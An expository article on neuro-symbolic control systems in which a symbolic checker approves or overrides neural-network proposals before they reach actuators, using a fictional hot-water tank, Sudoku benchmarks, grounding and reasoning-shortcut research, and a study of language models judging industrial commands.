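# Neuro-symbolic control systems in which symbolic constraints have the final say over neural outputs

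## What it means for symbolic constraints to have the final say

A neuro-symbolic control system runs physical equipment using a neural network, which engineers train on data, and a symbolic component, which they write as explicit rules, logic or equations. In many such systems, the rules are only advisory or are used only in training. Where symbolic constraints have the final say, the network may read the sensors, flag a fault, interpret an operator's sentence or suggest the next action, but no suggested action reaches a valve or motor until the symbolic component accepts it.

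### The control loop, and a tank

A control loop has four parts. A sensor measures something, a controller computes a command from the measurement, an actuator (a valve, a motor, a heating element) carries the command out, and the plant responds. "Plant" is the engineers' word for whatever equipment or process is under control, a drone as much as a refinery. Then the sensor measures again and the cycle repeats. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping robots safe, write one cycle (in slightly different letters) as

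$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k, u_k, d_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command, and $d_k$ is a disturbance. The disturbance covers everything the model cannot predict: wind, a worn motor, errors in the model itself.

The stages that follow all use the same example, a fictional tank with an inlet valve and a heater, from which people draw hot water. The tank must never hold more than 100 litres, and the water must never exceed 90 °C. The example is closely based on *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which uses a hot-water tank with the same parts and capacity; the temperature limit is added here. In the paper, the heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how, so a learning controller has to find a way of running it that uses little energy.

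A real tank like this would need only a float switch and a thermostat. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) advises against adding a separate safety check wherever a simple controller can meet the requirements. The tank stands in for plants where a simple controller can't meet them.

### Logic that shapes the network and logic that decides

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing nodes joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples or earn a high score. The network stores what it learns in these weights rather than as written rules. A symbolic system derives conclusions by applying human-readable rules to statements with fixed meanings, such as "the inlet is open" or "the level is above 99 litres". According to Scientific American, neural networks are fast and creative but unreliable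 outside their training data, while symbolic systems have clear workings but struggle with messy material such as human language.

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted combinations of neural and symbolic components into six types by how the parts connect. One division among these types matters for control.

In some of his types, symbolic reasoning generates the network's training data, or engineers build the rules into the network's structure or training objective. After training, the system uses the network's output unchanged. d'Avila Garcez (2025) points out in *Neurosymbolic AI* that in this kind of integration the data may contradict the rules, and learning may then revise them. That makes sense for a system meant to discover things, but not for a constraint such as an overflow limit.

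In other types, the logic stays outside the network and runs at run time. A symbolic program calls the network as a subroutine, or the network turns images into symbols and a separate reasoner processes them. d'Avila Garcez calls these hybrid systems and gives the example of a language model whose outputs a proof assistant checks. The chess program Stockfish similarly combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. It never plays a move that is missing from the tree, even if the network badly misjudges a position.

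Authority in a hybrid design depends on which component writes to the actuator. If the software can ignore the reasoner's verdict, that verdict is only advisory.

### Propose, check, fall back

Call the network the proposer and the symbolic component that judges its suggestions the checker. The common scheme then fits in one formula:

$$u = \begin{cases} N(x) & \text{if the checker accepts } N(x) \text{ in state } s \\ B(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

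$N(x)$ is the action the network computes from its input $x$, which could be a camera image, a sentence or a row of sensor readings. $s$ is the plant state available to the checker. $B(s)$ is the fallback action, which depends on the state and not on the network. Hsu and colleagues and Hobbs and colleagues both give versions of this formula. In the tank example, if the network outputs a command to open the inlet at 99 litres, the checker rejects it, and the fallback closes the inlet and switches off the heater.

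The checker works from a specification, which contains all the constraints and assumptions that the engineers have written down. The constraints are hard, meaning that every executed action must satisfy them, whereas a controller can accept a penalty in return for enough gain elsewhere. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proposal that violates the specification.

A checker that refuses everything is sound, so a useful checker must also refuse little that it could safely have allowed. Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that avoids all collisions by never moving, and with early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they could not secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway.

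Checking only the current state can also miss a violation that can no longer be prevented. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but no brake can stop it in time. Similarly, if the tank holds 99 litres, two litres a second are coming in, nobody is drawing water and the valve needs three seconds to close, the level is within the limit but the tank is certain to overflow. The safe set therefore excludes such states and contains only those from which some permitted sequence of actions keeps the constraints satisfied for ever.

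The checker must therefore test whether, after the proposed action, the fallback could still keep the plant within its limits from then on. Hsu and colleagues turn this test into a general theorem, and for the formula above the proof is a short induction. The plant starts in a state from which the fallback works. At each cycle, if the checker accepts the proposal, the test guarantees that the fallback also works from the next state. If the checker rejects it, the fallback runs and, by the definition of a working fallback, keeps the plant among such states. The plant therefore never violates a constraint, however many cycles it runs.

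The argument does not depend on how $N$ works, so it holds for a well-trained network, a badly trained one, and one that an attacker has tampered with. The fallback may never run; the checker only has to keep it available.

### After a refusal

The formula leaves open what $B(s)$ amounts to in practice. There are four possible responses to an unacceptable proposal, and designs often combine them.

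The checker can reject a proposal and request another, which suits a proposer that can generate several options. In one variant from Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield (their name for the checker) executes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield selects an action outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe.

Alternatively, it can change the proposal only as much as the constraints require. If the network proposes full heater power and the tank can take at most 40 per cent, the heater runs at 40 per cent. The fallback then depends on the proposal as well as the state.

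The symbolic layer can switch to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified, as in the classic Simplex architecture. Hobbs and colleagues separate recovery controllers, which get the plant out of danger and hand control back as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the task with some loss of performance. Most of the literature concerns correcting the neural output or switching controllers. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) sorts existing work on safe policies into these two groups, which it calls action projection and action replacement.

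Or the system can call a person. Hobbs and colleagues recount a case that shows the limits of this. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The cockpit gave audible warnings and the instructor shouted over the radio, but nobody in the aircraft could act on either. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The proposer here was human, but the same problem arises when it is a neural network. Some command is still running the plant while a person decides or the network computes a second proposal, so both options need a safe fallback command in the meantime.

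### Five conditions

A safety guarantee establishes a set of conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failures. Hsu and colleagues reject the common complaint that such guarantees promise "absolute safety". The guarantee for the scheme above has five conditions, all of which must hold at once. If one fails, the plant may well stay safe, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

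1. The facts given to the checker are right. Turning sensor data or language into the symbols that the rules refer to is called grounding, and the checker has no way past a mistake made there. If the level sensor sticks at 60 litres, the checker will correctly approve opening the inlet of a full tank. Most methods in the review by Hsu and colleagues assume an accurate estimate of every relevant quantity, an assumption that they say modern robots increasingly strain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in physical systems, adds that the estimates must be fresh and must come with justified bounds on their error.

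2. The model of the plant holds. If the engineers assumed an inflow of at most two litres a second and a new pump delivers three, the checker's forecasts are wrong. Hobbs and colleagues are blunt about it: once the real system deviates significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. Alshiekh and colleagues build the limitation into their mathematics. They compute the shield by solving a game against the environment, and any play in which the environment departs from the model counts as a win for the shield.

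3. The constraints are the right ones. The fictional tank has two limits, and both permit running the heater with no water in the tank. A perfect checker would allow it.

4. No path leads round the check. The proof concerns commands that pass through the checker. If a technician's laptop, a forgotten maintenance program or the network itself can write to the valve directly, the proof has nothing to offer on that route. The check also brings new parts with it, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that these add components that can fail and widen the surface open to cyberattack.

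5. A safe fallback exists, and the plant starts in a state where it works. A ground vehicle can usually stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so its fallback may be a holding circle, and a spacecraft may need a safe orbit. For the tank, closing the inlet and cutting the heater seems an obvious choice. But Alshiekh and colleagues also require that their tank never run dry, and under that rule a permanently closed inlet is unsafe, because people go on drawing water. Repairing the constraints can break the fallback.

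### Names and origins

"Symbolic primacy" is a descriptive label for the rule that the symbolic component decides what the system executes. The same principle has several better-known names, partly because people in different fields have repeatedly reinvented it, as Hobbs and colleagues observe. They call it runtime assurance, which means monitoring an untrusted controller during operation and intervening when it nears a violation. They list sandboxing, emergency braking and conflict resolution among its other names.

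Shielding comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Engineers compute a shield from a model of the controlled system and a temporal specification, which is a set of rules about when and in what order events may happen. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the existing controller as a black box and overriding it only when the specification would otherwise be violated.

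Control engineers use the term "safety filter", which the tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines as a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention scheme. This definition is equivalent to the formula above. Many writers reserve the term for a checker that adjusts a continuous signal as little as possible, which is the more useful sense when shields are also under discussion. "Inversion of control" comes from software engineering, where a framework calls the programmer's code instead of the other way round. Applied to a plant, it means that the rule-based program calls the network when it needs a suggestion, and the network has no direct connection to the actuators.

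These terms overlap but are not synonyms. Hsu and colleagues include filters with neural-network monitors in their category of safety filters, but symbolic primacy excludes these filters, which they note come with no guarantees.

The idea is much older than neural networks. An interlock is a rule that forbids an action while the plant is in a given state. In nineteenth-century railway signal boxes, bars between the levers physically stopped a signalman from clearing a signal while the points were set for a conflicting route. Factories and power stations later used relays and then programmable controllers for the same purpose. In all these systems, a person or a simple automatic controller proposed the action, and the rule depended only on the present state. Controllers then became too complicated to verify, which gave engineers a reason to put checks around software as well as people. Computers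 also became fast enough to simulate a recovery manoeuvre while the machine was running, as the F-16 system, in service since 2014, does. In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues adapted an existing proposal for shields around conventional systems to a controller that was still learning by trial and error.

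## Where neural networks are strong and why they do not guarantee constraints

Neural networks are most useful in a control loop for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as reading a gauge from a camera image. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) use the example of a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image, which can take $2^{256}$ forms. No engineer could list the forms that show a needle in the red zone, but a network trained on labelled photographs does not need such a list.

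Detecting anomalies in plant data is a similar task. A large plant has many sensors whose readings rise and fall together, and a fault may first appear as an odd combination of readings that are each within their own limits. After training on normal operation, a network can score how unusual a combination is. Engineers still have to choose the score that sets off the alarm, and a more sensitive setting catches more faults but also causes more false alarms.

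A weld-inspection project divides the work between neural networks and a knowledge graph, according to Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*. Students train the networks to spot cracks, porosity and undercut in welds, while the graph, a web of linked facts, holds the engineering rules. If a network flags porosity, the graph links it to likely causes, such as too high a travel speed, and the system suggests a new setting. A welder decides whether to apply it, so the rules are only advisory. The team is still training and testing the networks, and how reliably they find defects is not yet known.

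Neural networks can also interpret everyday language. If an operator types "have it hot by six, but go easy on the electricity", a network can turn the sentence into a heating schedule, even though the operator named neither a temperature nor a command. Networks can propose an action quickly when an exhaustive search would take too long.

The tank's rules, by contrast, each fit on one line, and a short program can check a proposed command against all of them. The level must stay at or below 100 litres (a limit). The heater must stay off while the tank is empty (an interlock). Filling must come before heating (an ordering), and two schedules must not set 50 °C and 80 °C for the same moment (consistency). Rules work badly in other settings. Belle and Marcus point out that almost no application has all the relevant knowledge written down, and that few statements about the world hold without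 exception.

### The argument from Sudoku

A network could also learn to stay below 100 litres from examples, so the split needs an argument. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, supply one. They hold that designers should prefer symbolic integration to pure learning when three conditions are met:

1. hard constraints exist and someone can specify them;
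2. checking an answer costs little compared with finding one;
3. violations are expensive.

The test case is Sudoku, in which the player fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains the digits 1 to 9. Checking a finished grid takes time proportional to the number of cells, but finding one may take exponential search for large grids. Sudoku also makes a clean experiment because a researcher can make the puzzles harder by giving fewer digits at the start, without changing the rules.

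SATNet, a network with a layer that approximates logical reasoning in continuous numbers, solved 98.3 per cent of test puzzles that had 31 to 42 given digits and resembled its training puzzles. It solved only 3.2 per cent of puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits. Such a change between training and use is called a distribution shift. AKOrN, a network of artificial oscillators, solved 89.5 per cent of the harder puzzles, but it needed to make 4,096 attempts at each one and choose among them by vote. NeurASP uses a network only to read the digits, then passes the puzzle to a symbolic solver. It satisfied every constraint as long as the network had read the digits correctly.

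NeurASP also needed just 25 training examples, against 216,000 for a network that had to learn the rules from data. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NeurASP's network only reads the problem and a solver does the reasoning. Kong and colleagues accept this but argue that turning a reasoning problem into a reading problem is precisely the advantage. That is a fair answer for an engineer choosing a design, but it means the 100 per cent is a result about the solver and provides little evidence of how well a network performs when it proposes solutions under supervision.

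A newer network, BloGDiT, has apparently beaten AKOrN's score. Wizwand's leaderboard *Sudoku Solving on Sudoku Hard* listed it at 94.1 per cent in May 2026. The puzzles seem to be the same shifted set, since the leaderboard lists SATNet at 3.2 per cent, but a leaderboard of this kind is weaker evidence than a paper.

### A high average and a single answer

Accuracy is measured over many outputs. Kong and colleagues note that even if a network is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the network alone provides no way to know whether a particular output is correct. A checker tests that particular output.

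The difference matters more in control than in puzzles because a controller makes many more decisions. If the tank's network issues one command a second and 99.9 per cent of its commands are acceptable, it issues about 86 unacceptable ones a day. These will not be evenly spaced. The SATNet result suggests that errors can cluster when conditions change, and conditions in a plant change with the season, with wear or with a new pump. The network's test accuracy is therefore a reliable guide to its future accuracy only if future inputs resemble the test set.

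A network's confidence can't guarantee that its output satisfies a constraint, because networks often give high confidence to wrong outputs. Asking a language model to check its own answer doesn't provide a guarantee either, since the check relies on the same learned patterns that produced the answer.

Neural networks do not guarantee constraints because training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over a finite set of examples and does not examine inputs outside that set. Belle and Marcus add that a network typically computes a probability for each possible outcome, including the forbidden ones. Training can make a forbidden outcome very unlikely without ruling it out.

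Some neural networks never make errors on their task. A single artificial neuron, for example, can compute the logical AND of two inputs correctly every time. Kong and colleagues' claim that for any computable function there are inputs on which a trained model gives the wrong result with non-negligible probability is therefore false. But there is usually no proof that the particular network in use is free of errors, and such proofs are hard to produce for large networks that read raw images or text.

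### Propose, verify, solve

Kong and colleagues turn their position into a design rule called the certification invariant. Under this rule, a system is certified only if every answer it gives has first passed a symbolic check against the constraints. A single route that lets unchecked answers reach the user disqualifies the system.

The proposer-verifier-solver framework adds a feedback loop to the scheme of propose, check and fall back. When the symbolic verifier rejects the network's solution, it lists the faults, for instance that cells (3,4) and (3,7) both contain a 5. The system adds this list to the network's input without changing the network's weights, and the network proposes another solution. If the verifier still rejects the network's solution after a fixed number of rounds, a symbolic solver takes over and either finds a valid solution or proves that none exists.

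The loop returns a solution only if the verifier has accepted it or the solver has produced it. If both components are sound, every solution the loop returns is valid.

Giving symbolic constraints the final say separates this design from two more common ones. One turns the rules into a soft training signal, as SATNet does. In the other, a language model can call a solver as a tool but doesn't have to. Drawing on earlier work, Kong and colleagues list three ways tool-using models fail: they answer without calling the tool, translate the problem wrongly, or discard a correct result. An enforced check prevents the first and third failures, but a mistranslated problem still gets through because the solver returns a correct answer to the wrong problem.

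Proponents of symbolic control also object to using a second neural network as the judge. A learned judge sometimes accepts bad answers, so its approval makes an answer only probably correct. They accept using a language model to translate a claim into formal logic, as long as a sound program checks the result.

Networks can also speed up a solver's search by predicting a good order in which to try the possibilities. A bad order slows the search but cannot produce a wrong answer, so search guidance is one of the safest uses of a network.

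The paper unintentionally shows how much depends on which constraints are written down. The verification procedure in its appendix checks that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, but not that the grid keeps the digits given at the start. A network that had memorised one finished grid could return it for every puzzle and pass every time, and the proof would still hold because the grid satisfies every listed constraint. Checking the given digits as well would fix this.

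Sudoku also has little need for a neural proposer. Kong and colleagues put neural inference at about 10 milliseconds and a good symbolic solver's time on the hardest puzzles at about 42 microseconds. The symbolic fallback is more than two hundred times faster than the neural "fast path", even before counting AKOrN's thousands of attempts. Once the digits are in symbolic form, it makes sense to drop the proposer altogether. Control problems differ because their fallback is often safe but wasteful, such as switching off a heater.

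### From a finished grid to a running plant

Kong and colleagues compare results from three other fields to show that the pattern extends beyond Sudoku. They label the final figures "certified", though the label fits some of the figures better than others.

It fits theorem proving. The Lean proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof, and a system called BFS-Prover-V2 proved 95.08 per cent of the problems in a standard collection. The rest are unproved, but none is falsely proved. (The figure of about 53 per cent that they set beside it comes from a different system limited to one attempt, so the gap reflects the extra search as well as the checking.)

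One route-planning task requires visiting 100 stops within set time windows. Early neural planners produced infeasible routes 38.22 per cent of the time, and a newer method with up to ten rounds of refinement reduced this to 0.03 per cent. Checking a route against its time windows is exact, so a system that enforced the check could reject the remaining infeasible routes too.

Unit tests are not a sound checker for generated code, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems rose from 80 to 91 per cent when the model wrote its own tests, read the failures and tried again. That increase is a good argument for feedback, but it does not guarantee that any particular program is correct.

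Plants add a difficulty that none of these cases has, because their state keeps changing while the network makes another attempt, as when the tank continues to fill. Checking a valve command also requires looking ahead, unlike checking a finished grid, because a command that is legal now can make a later violation unavoidable, as with the tank at 99 litres. The second condition, that checking requires little computation, may therefore no longer hold.

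Kong and colleagues acknowledge that exact checking can require a lot of computation for harder classes of problem. They suggest partial checks, and a safe template to fall back on when a check runs out of time. For a plant, someone has to design that template. A Sudoku solver can finish its task by proving that no solution exists, but a plant controller that finds no solution still has to act if a tank is about to overflow.

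### Whether scale will close the gap

Kong and colleagues think the strongest objection to their position is that a large enough network, trained on enough solved problems, might learn the rules so thoroughly that a separate checker would add nothing. Larger networks with more data have often succeeded at tasks that people said could not be learned without hand-built knowledge, such as protein folding.

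They reply that networks still break rules in tests, that in theory they always will, and that even if they nearly stopped, a symbolic check would take far less computation than a giant network doing the same job. The theoretical argument relies on the overstated claim about computable functions, so the reply depends mostly on the test results and the savings in computation.

Their main evidence on large language models is that GPT-5 solved 33 per cent of the hard set in Sudoku-Bench. This was progress, since Seely (2025) reported that the best models solved fewer than 15 per cent of the puzzles unaided when the benchmark was introduced. But developers have since released several stronger models, so the 33 per cent figure reflects only what models could do in 2025.

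Sudoku-Bench tests inventive reasoning as much as careful rule-following, because most of its puzzles add unusual rules. Sakana AI (2025), which made the benchmark, reports that models typically place digits in locally consistent steps until a contradiction appears late in the puzzle. Some models then present an almost complete grid, while others declare the puzzle unsolvable. The benchmark counts both as failures, although a model that gives up has not broken any constraint.

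*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026), a later test of 51 language models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, supports both sides. GPT-5.2 solved 0.33 per cent with no reasoning effort and 27.0 per cent at the maximum setting. On 84 puzzles that it tried in two ways, it solved 20.2 per cent in a single answer and 56.0 per cent when it could make moves one at a time and have a symbolic checker report which rules it had broken. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2, so these scores do not show the present limit.

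The result hardest to reconcile with Kong and colleagues' argument comes from a very small network. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 800,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on 1,000 difficult Sudoku puzzles. The system keeps the set of digits still possible for each cell. The network removes digits it classifies as impossible, and when the grid is neither finished nor contradictory, the system guesses a digit for one cell and continues. No program checks the rows, columns and boxes. The model solved 99.999 per cent of 422,786 test puzzles. In 1.27 million evaluations, it gave four wrong answers and otherwise answered correctly or abstained.

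Kong and colleagues say they would be refuted by a purely neural system that breaks the rules less than 1 per cent of the time on a shifted benchmark fixed in advance, with no symbolic checker at run time and no constraints built into its architecture. The small model does not fully meet these conditions. Its test puzzles come from the same benchmark as its training puzzles, and Davis and colleagues call the method neuro-symbolic because the network works on the same kind of record of remaining possibilities that search-based solvers keep. Still, it makes the claim that learned solvers' rate of rule-breaking levels off well above 1 per cent look fragile.

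Four errors in 1.27 million is roughly one in 317,000. A controller with that error rate, issuing one command a second, would issue a wrong one every three or four days. Davis and colleagues say that they measure their model's soundness but cannot guarantee it. Each of their puzzles has exactly one solution, so any wrong grid must break a rule or alter a given digit, and a complete check would have caught all four errors. Kong and colleagues report that checking a grid takes under a microsecond. Where a sound check is this fast, there is little reason to leave it out, however good the network becomes.

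### Training the constraints in

The alternative is to make the network itself respect the rules. The simplest way is a penalty. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{task error}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{violation}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data and $\lambda$ sets the price of a violation. For the tank, the task error might be energy use and the violation the litres spilled. If running close to the brim saves enough energy, the cheapest policy spills now and then. A higher price makes spills rarer, but the penalty acts only through an average over situations that occur in training.

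Differentiable logic is a more refined penalty. A rule that is simply true or false gives training no direction, since a small change to the weights usually leaves the answer the same. Designers therefore replace truth with a number between 0 and 1. For the rule "never open the inlet above 99 litres", the degree of violation could be

$$P(\text{level above 99}) \times P(\text{open inlet})$$

with both probabilities coming from the network, and training pushes the product towards zero. At run time the valve has to be either open or closed, and Kong and colleagues point out that converting graded values into discrete choices lets violations back in. Belle and Marcus likewise warn that a network may not obey, after training, the knowledge that designers put into its training objective, and that it may learn a different property from the intended one.

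Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price with a budget. In reinforcement learning a controller improves by trial and error to collect reward, and in the usual constrained version it solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the control policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ the cost of any violation and $d$ the budget. The constraint is again on an average. If $d$ is one litre of spilled water a day, a policy that spills nothing for 99 days and 100 litres on the hundredth is within budget. Setting $d$ to zero would forbid spills altogether, but only if the learner knew the true average. It has to estimate it from a limited number of runs, and it may spill water while it learns.

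Testing the trained network afterwards also gives statistical evidence. A network with violation rate $p$ has probability $(1-p)^n$ of passing $n$ independent trials without a violation. Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives $p \approx 3/n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one command in a million violates a constraint, engineers need about three million trials without a violation, all under the conditions in which the plant will operate.

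Some constraints can be built into a network. Its last layer can map any number into the range from 0 to 100 per cent, so the heater command always stays in that range, whatever the weights. Kong and colleagues consider this kind of built-in enforcement sufficient for simple continuous constraints. The overflow limit is harder to build in because it depends on the water level and the inflow as well as on the command.

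### A comparison from prediction

Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, tested soft and hard constraints in the same network. Their system uses the first half of a sequence of human actions to predict the person's goal and up to three next actions, as an assistive robot might need to, but it does not control anything. A hand-written hierarchy links 85 kinds of action to eight goals, and the main rule is that every predicted action must be one that can belong to the predicted goal.

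Soleimani and colleagues scored a prediction as correct if the true next action was among the five highest-ranked candidates. The rules alone, which choose common actions that fit the most likely goal, reached 56.5 per cent. The network alone reached 80.4 per cent, but 5.0 per cent of its predicted sequences broke the rule. Adding differentiable logic to the training cut violations to 2.0 per cent. They then added a mask that sets the score of every action outside the predicted goal to minus infinity, so that the system cannot choose it. Violations fell to zero, and accuracy was 81.5 per cent.

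The gain of 1.1 points is small, and the 15,002 sequences are synthetic, assembled from recorded clips. The more useful result is that the hard constraint did not reduce accuracy on this measure. The rules can exclude actions but have no good way to rank those that remain, so the network supplied the ranking.

The zero-violation result covers only the rule that the mask enforces. Under a second rule, one action may follow another only if the pair occurred in the training data. Soleimani and colleagues left this rule as a soft preference because real sequences contain new pairs. Over a quarter of the true test sequences fail a check that includes this rule, so enforcing it strictly would have ruled out correct predictions.

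The guarantee also held when the predictions got worse. On combinations of goals and sub-goals missing from the training data, the system identified the right goal only 53.9 per cent of the time, down from 77.5 per cent, but it still never broke the rule. In one test sequence, both this system and a competing network without a mask misclassified a morning routine as office work. The competing network then predicted that the person would get dressed, which contradicted the goal it had predicted, while the mask restricted the first system to actions that suit an office. The person then put on a jacket, which was consistent with the competing network's prediction.

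## Turning sensor data and language into facts the rules can use

A rule such as "keep the inlet closed above 99 litres" cannot take a camera image as input. Grounding first has to turn the image into a statement about the water level, and the system then applies the rule to that statement whether or not it is true. A neural network that does the grounding can therefore cause an overflow by underestimating the level, even if it has no direct control over the valves.

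### From an image to a verdict

Suppose the fictional tank has no level sensor, only a camera pointed at a gauge glass. A network turns the image, a grid of pixel values, into scores, say 0.97 for "below 99 litres" and 0.03 for "99 litres or more". If the first score meets a threshold of 0.9, the system sets the symbol `level_ok` to true. The system then applies the rule "open the inlet only if `level_ok`", using the symbol but not the image or the scores.

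A threshold discards information, since scores of 0.91 and 0.9999 produce the same symbol. The system can instead carry the probabilities through the logic. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the network gives 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability that the car must stop is 0.92. The system can also pass on every label that is still plausible and apply the rule to each.

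Similarly, a language model turns an operator's request to "top it up a little" into a proposed action, such as opening the inlet for ten seconds. The rules apply to that action rather than to the operator's words.

### A sound checker with a false symbol

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, write the whole chain as

$$p\big(g(f_\theta(x))\big)$$

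where $x$ is the raw input, $f_\theta$ is the neural network with weights $\theta$, $g$ is the grounding function that turns scores into symbols, and $p$ is the symbolic program. They also assume a function $\alpha$ that gives the true symbols for each input, the ones that a perfect observer would write down. The system is symbol correct on $x$ if $g(f_\theta(x)) = \alpha(x)$. It is output correct on $x$ if the final answer is the right one, however it came about.

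If the program gives the right answer for the true symbols, symbol correctness guarantees output correctness. Without symbol correctness, the output may be wrong. Suppose steam fogs the gauge glass while the tank holds 99.5 litres, and the network still gives 0.97 to "below 99 litres". `level_ok` should be false, and the program would then refuse to open the inlet. Instead, the program receives true and allows the inlet to open.

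The checker has worked correctly, and the proof that it is sound is still valid, because the proof is about the symbols, not the water. Bembenek and Murray make the same point about a program that adds two handwritten digits. Anyone can prove that the sum is at least as large as either digit the network reports, but the proof applies to the digits on the paper only if the network has read them correctly.

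### Right answers from wrong symbols

However, a system can be output correct without being symbol correct. If the adding program receives 4 and 4 when the paper shows 3 and 5, it still returns 8. Bembenek and Murray also give an example in which this happens on every input. The program compares two handwritten bits and reports whether they differ. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the program's answer is always right even though both symbols are wrong.

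When engineers train the network through the rules, using only the final answers as labels, the system can predict accurately and comply with the rules while attaching the wrong meanings to the symbols. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. In their driving example, the rule is to stop for either a pedestrian or a red light, so the network can learn to set `red_light` for both, never set `pedestrian`, and still get every training decision right.

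The fault appears when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an emergency vehicle that may proceed if there are no pedestrians on the street. The network sets `pedestrian` to false when a person is there, so the vehicle drives towards them. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would not protect the person either, because it would rely on the same false value.

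*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, which are ways of swapping the symbols that leave the constraints satisfied. More varied training examples can break some symmetries. If the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 4 + 4 = 8 rules out this reading. But no amount of data fixes the two-bit example, and Bembenek and Murray show that for some programs, training on outputs alone cannot ensure correct symbols, whatever the network or algorithm. They note that this example is extreme, and that for many programs correct outputs are better evidence of correct symbols.

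The most direct way to prevent shortcuts is to label the symbols themselves, for example by marking which training images contain a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues note that such labels are usually unavailable because they are expensive, and that preventing shortcuts without them remains an open problem. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a cheaper approach that grounds each symbol through prototypes.

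The expense of labeling is often easier to justify for a control system. A tank's rules refer to a handful of symbols, and someone can label a few thousand gauge images in a week. Training a network directly on those labels penalizes it for swapping symbols, although it can still misread an image. Even when engineers train the network through the rules, they should measure the accuracy of each symbol separately, because the final decisions can be accurate even if the network has learned a shortcut.

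### Why the text of a command is not enough

A system can also translate a command perfectly and still lack the facts needed to judge it. "Open the inlet" is safe at 50 litres but dangerous at 99. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) studies such commands to programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machines. One of its examples is "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which should be allowed if the machine's light curtain, a row of protective beams, is clear, and refused if someone's arm is blocking it.

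They prove that no component that receives only the text can get such cases right. Let $\sigma(c,s)$ be the correct verdict for command $c$ in state $s$, and suppose that two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ require opposite verdicts:

$$\sigma(c,s_1) \neq \sigma(c,s_2)$$

A deterministic judge that receives only $c$ gets the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if the judge gives the verdict that is correct in the first case with probability $q$, it gives the verdict that is correct in the second with probability $1-q$, and the expected number of correct verdicts is still $q + (1-q) = 1$.

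The proof makes no assumption about how the judge works, so it applies to every language model, however capable. It applies even to a model with a copy of the rules, because the rules are also the same in both states. Without more information, the judge can avoid this result only by giving a third answer, that it declines to decide.

Taukoor and colleagues then tested four language models on 15 pairs of cases. Each pair combines one command with two machine states that require opposite verdicts. Twelve pairs differ in a single variable, and of these, five involve a filling station, three a mixing tank and four a safety door. The tank pairs closely resemble the fictional tank's rules. "Open inlet valve for filling" is forbidden at a level of 96 per cent and allowed at 50, and "switch the heater on" is forbidden at 92 °C and allowed at 40. In all twelve, both starting states obey the rules,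 and only carrying out the command where it is forbidden would break one. The other three pairs differ in several variables.

Each model judged every case with the command alone, then with the rules added, then with the current state added as well. Taukoor and colleagues asked five times and took the most frequent answer. A pair counted only if the model allowed the safe case and refused the unsafe one. The numbers of correct pairs, out of 15, were:

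| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The three successes without state happened by chance, because the two inputs in each of those pairs were identical and the model's answers varied from one call to the next.

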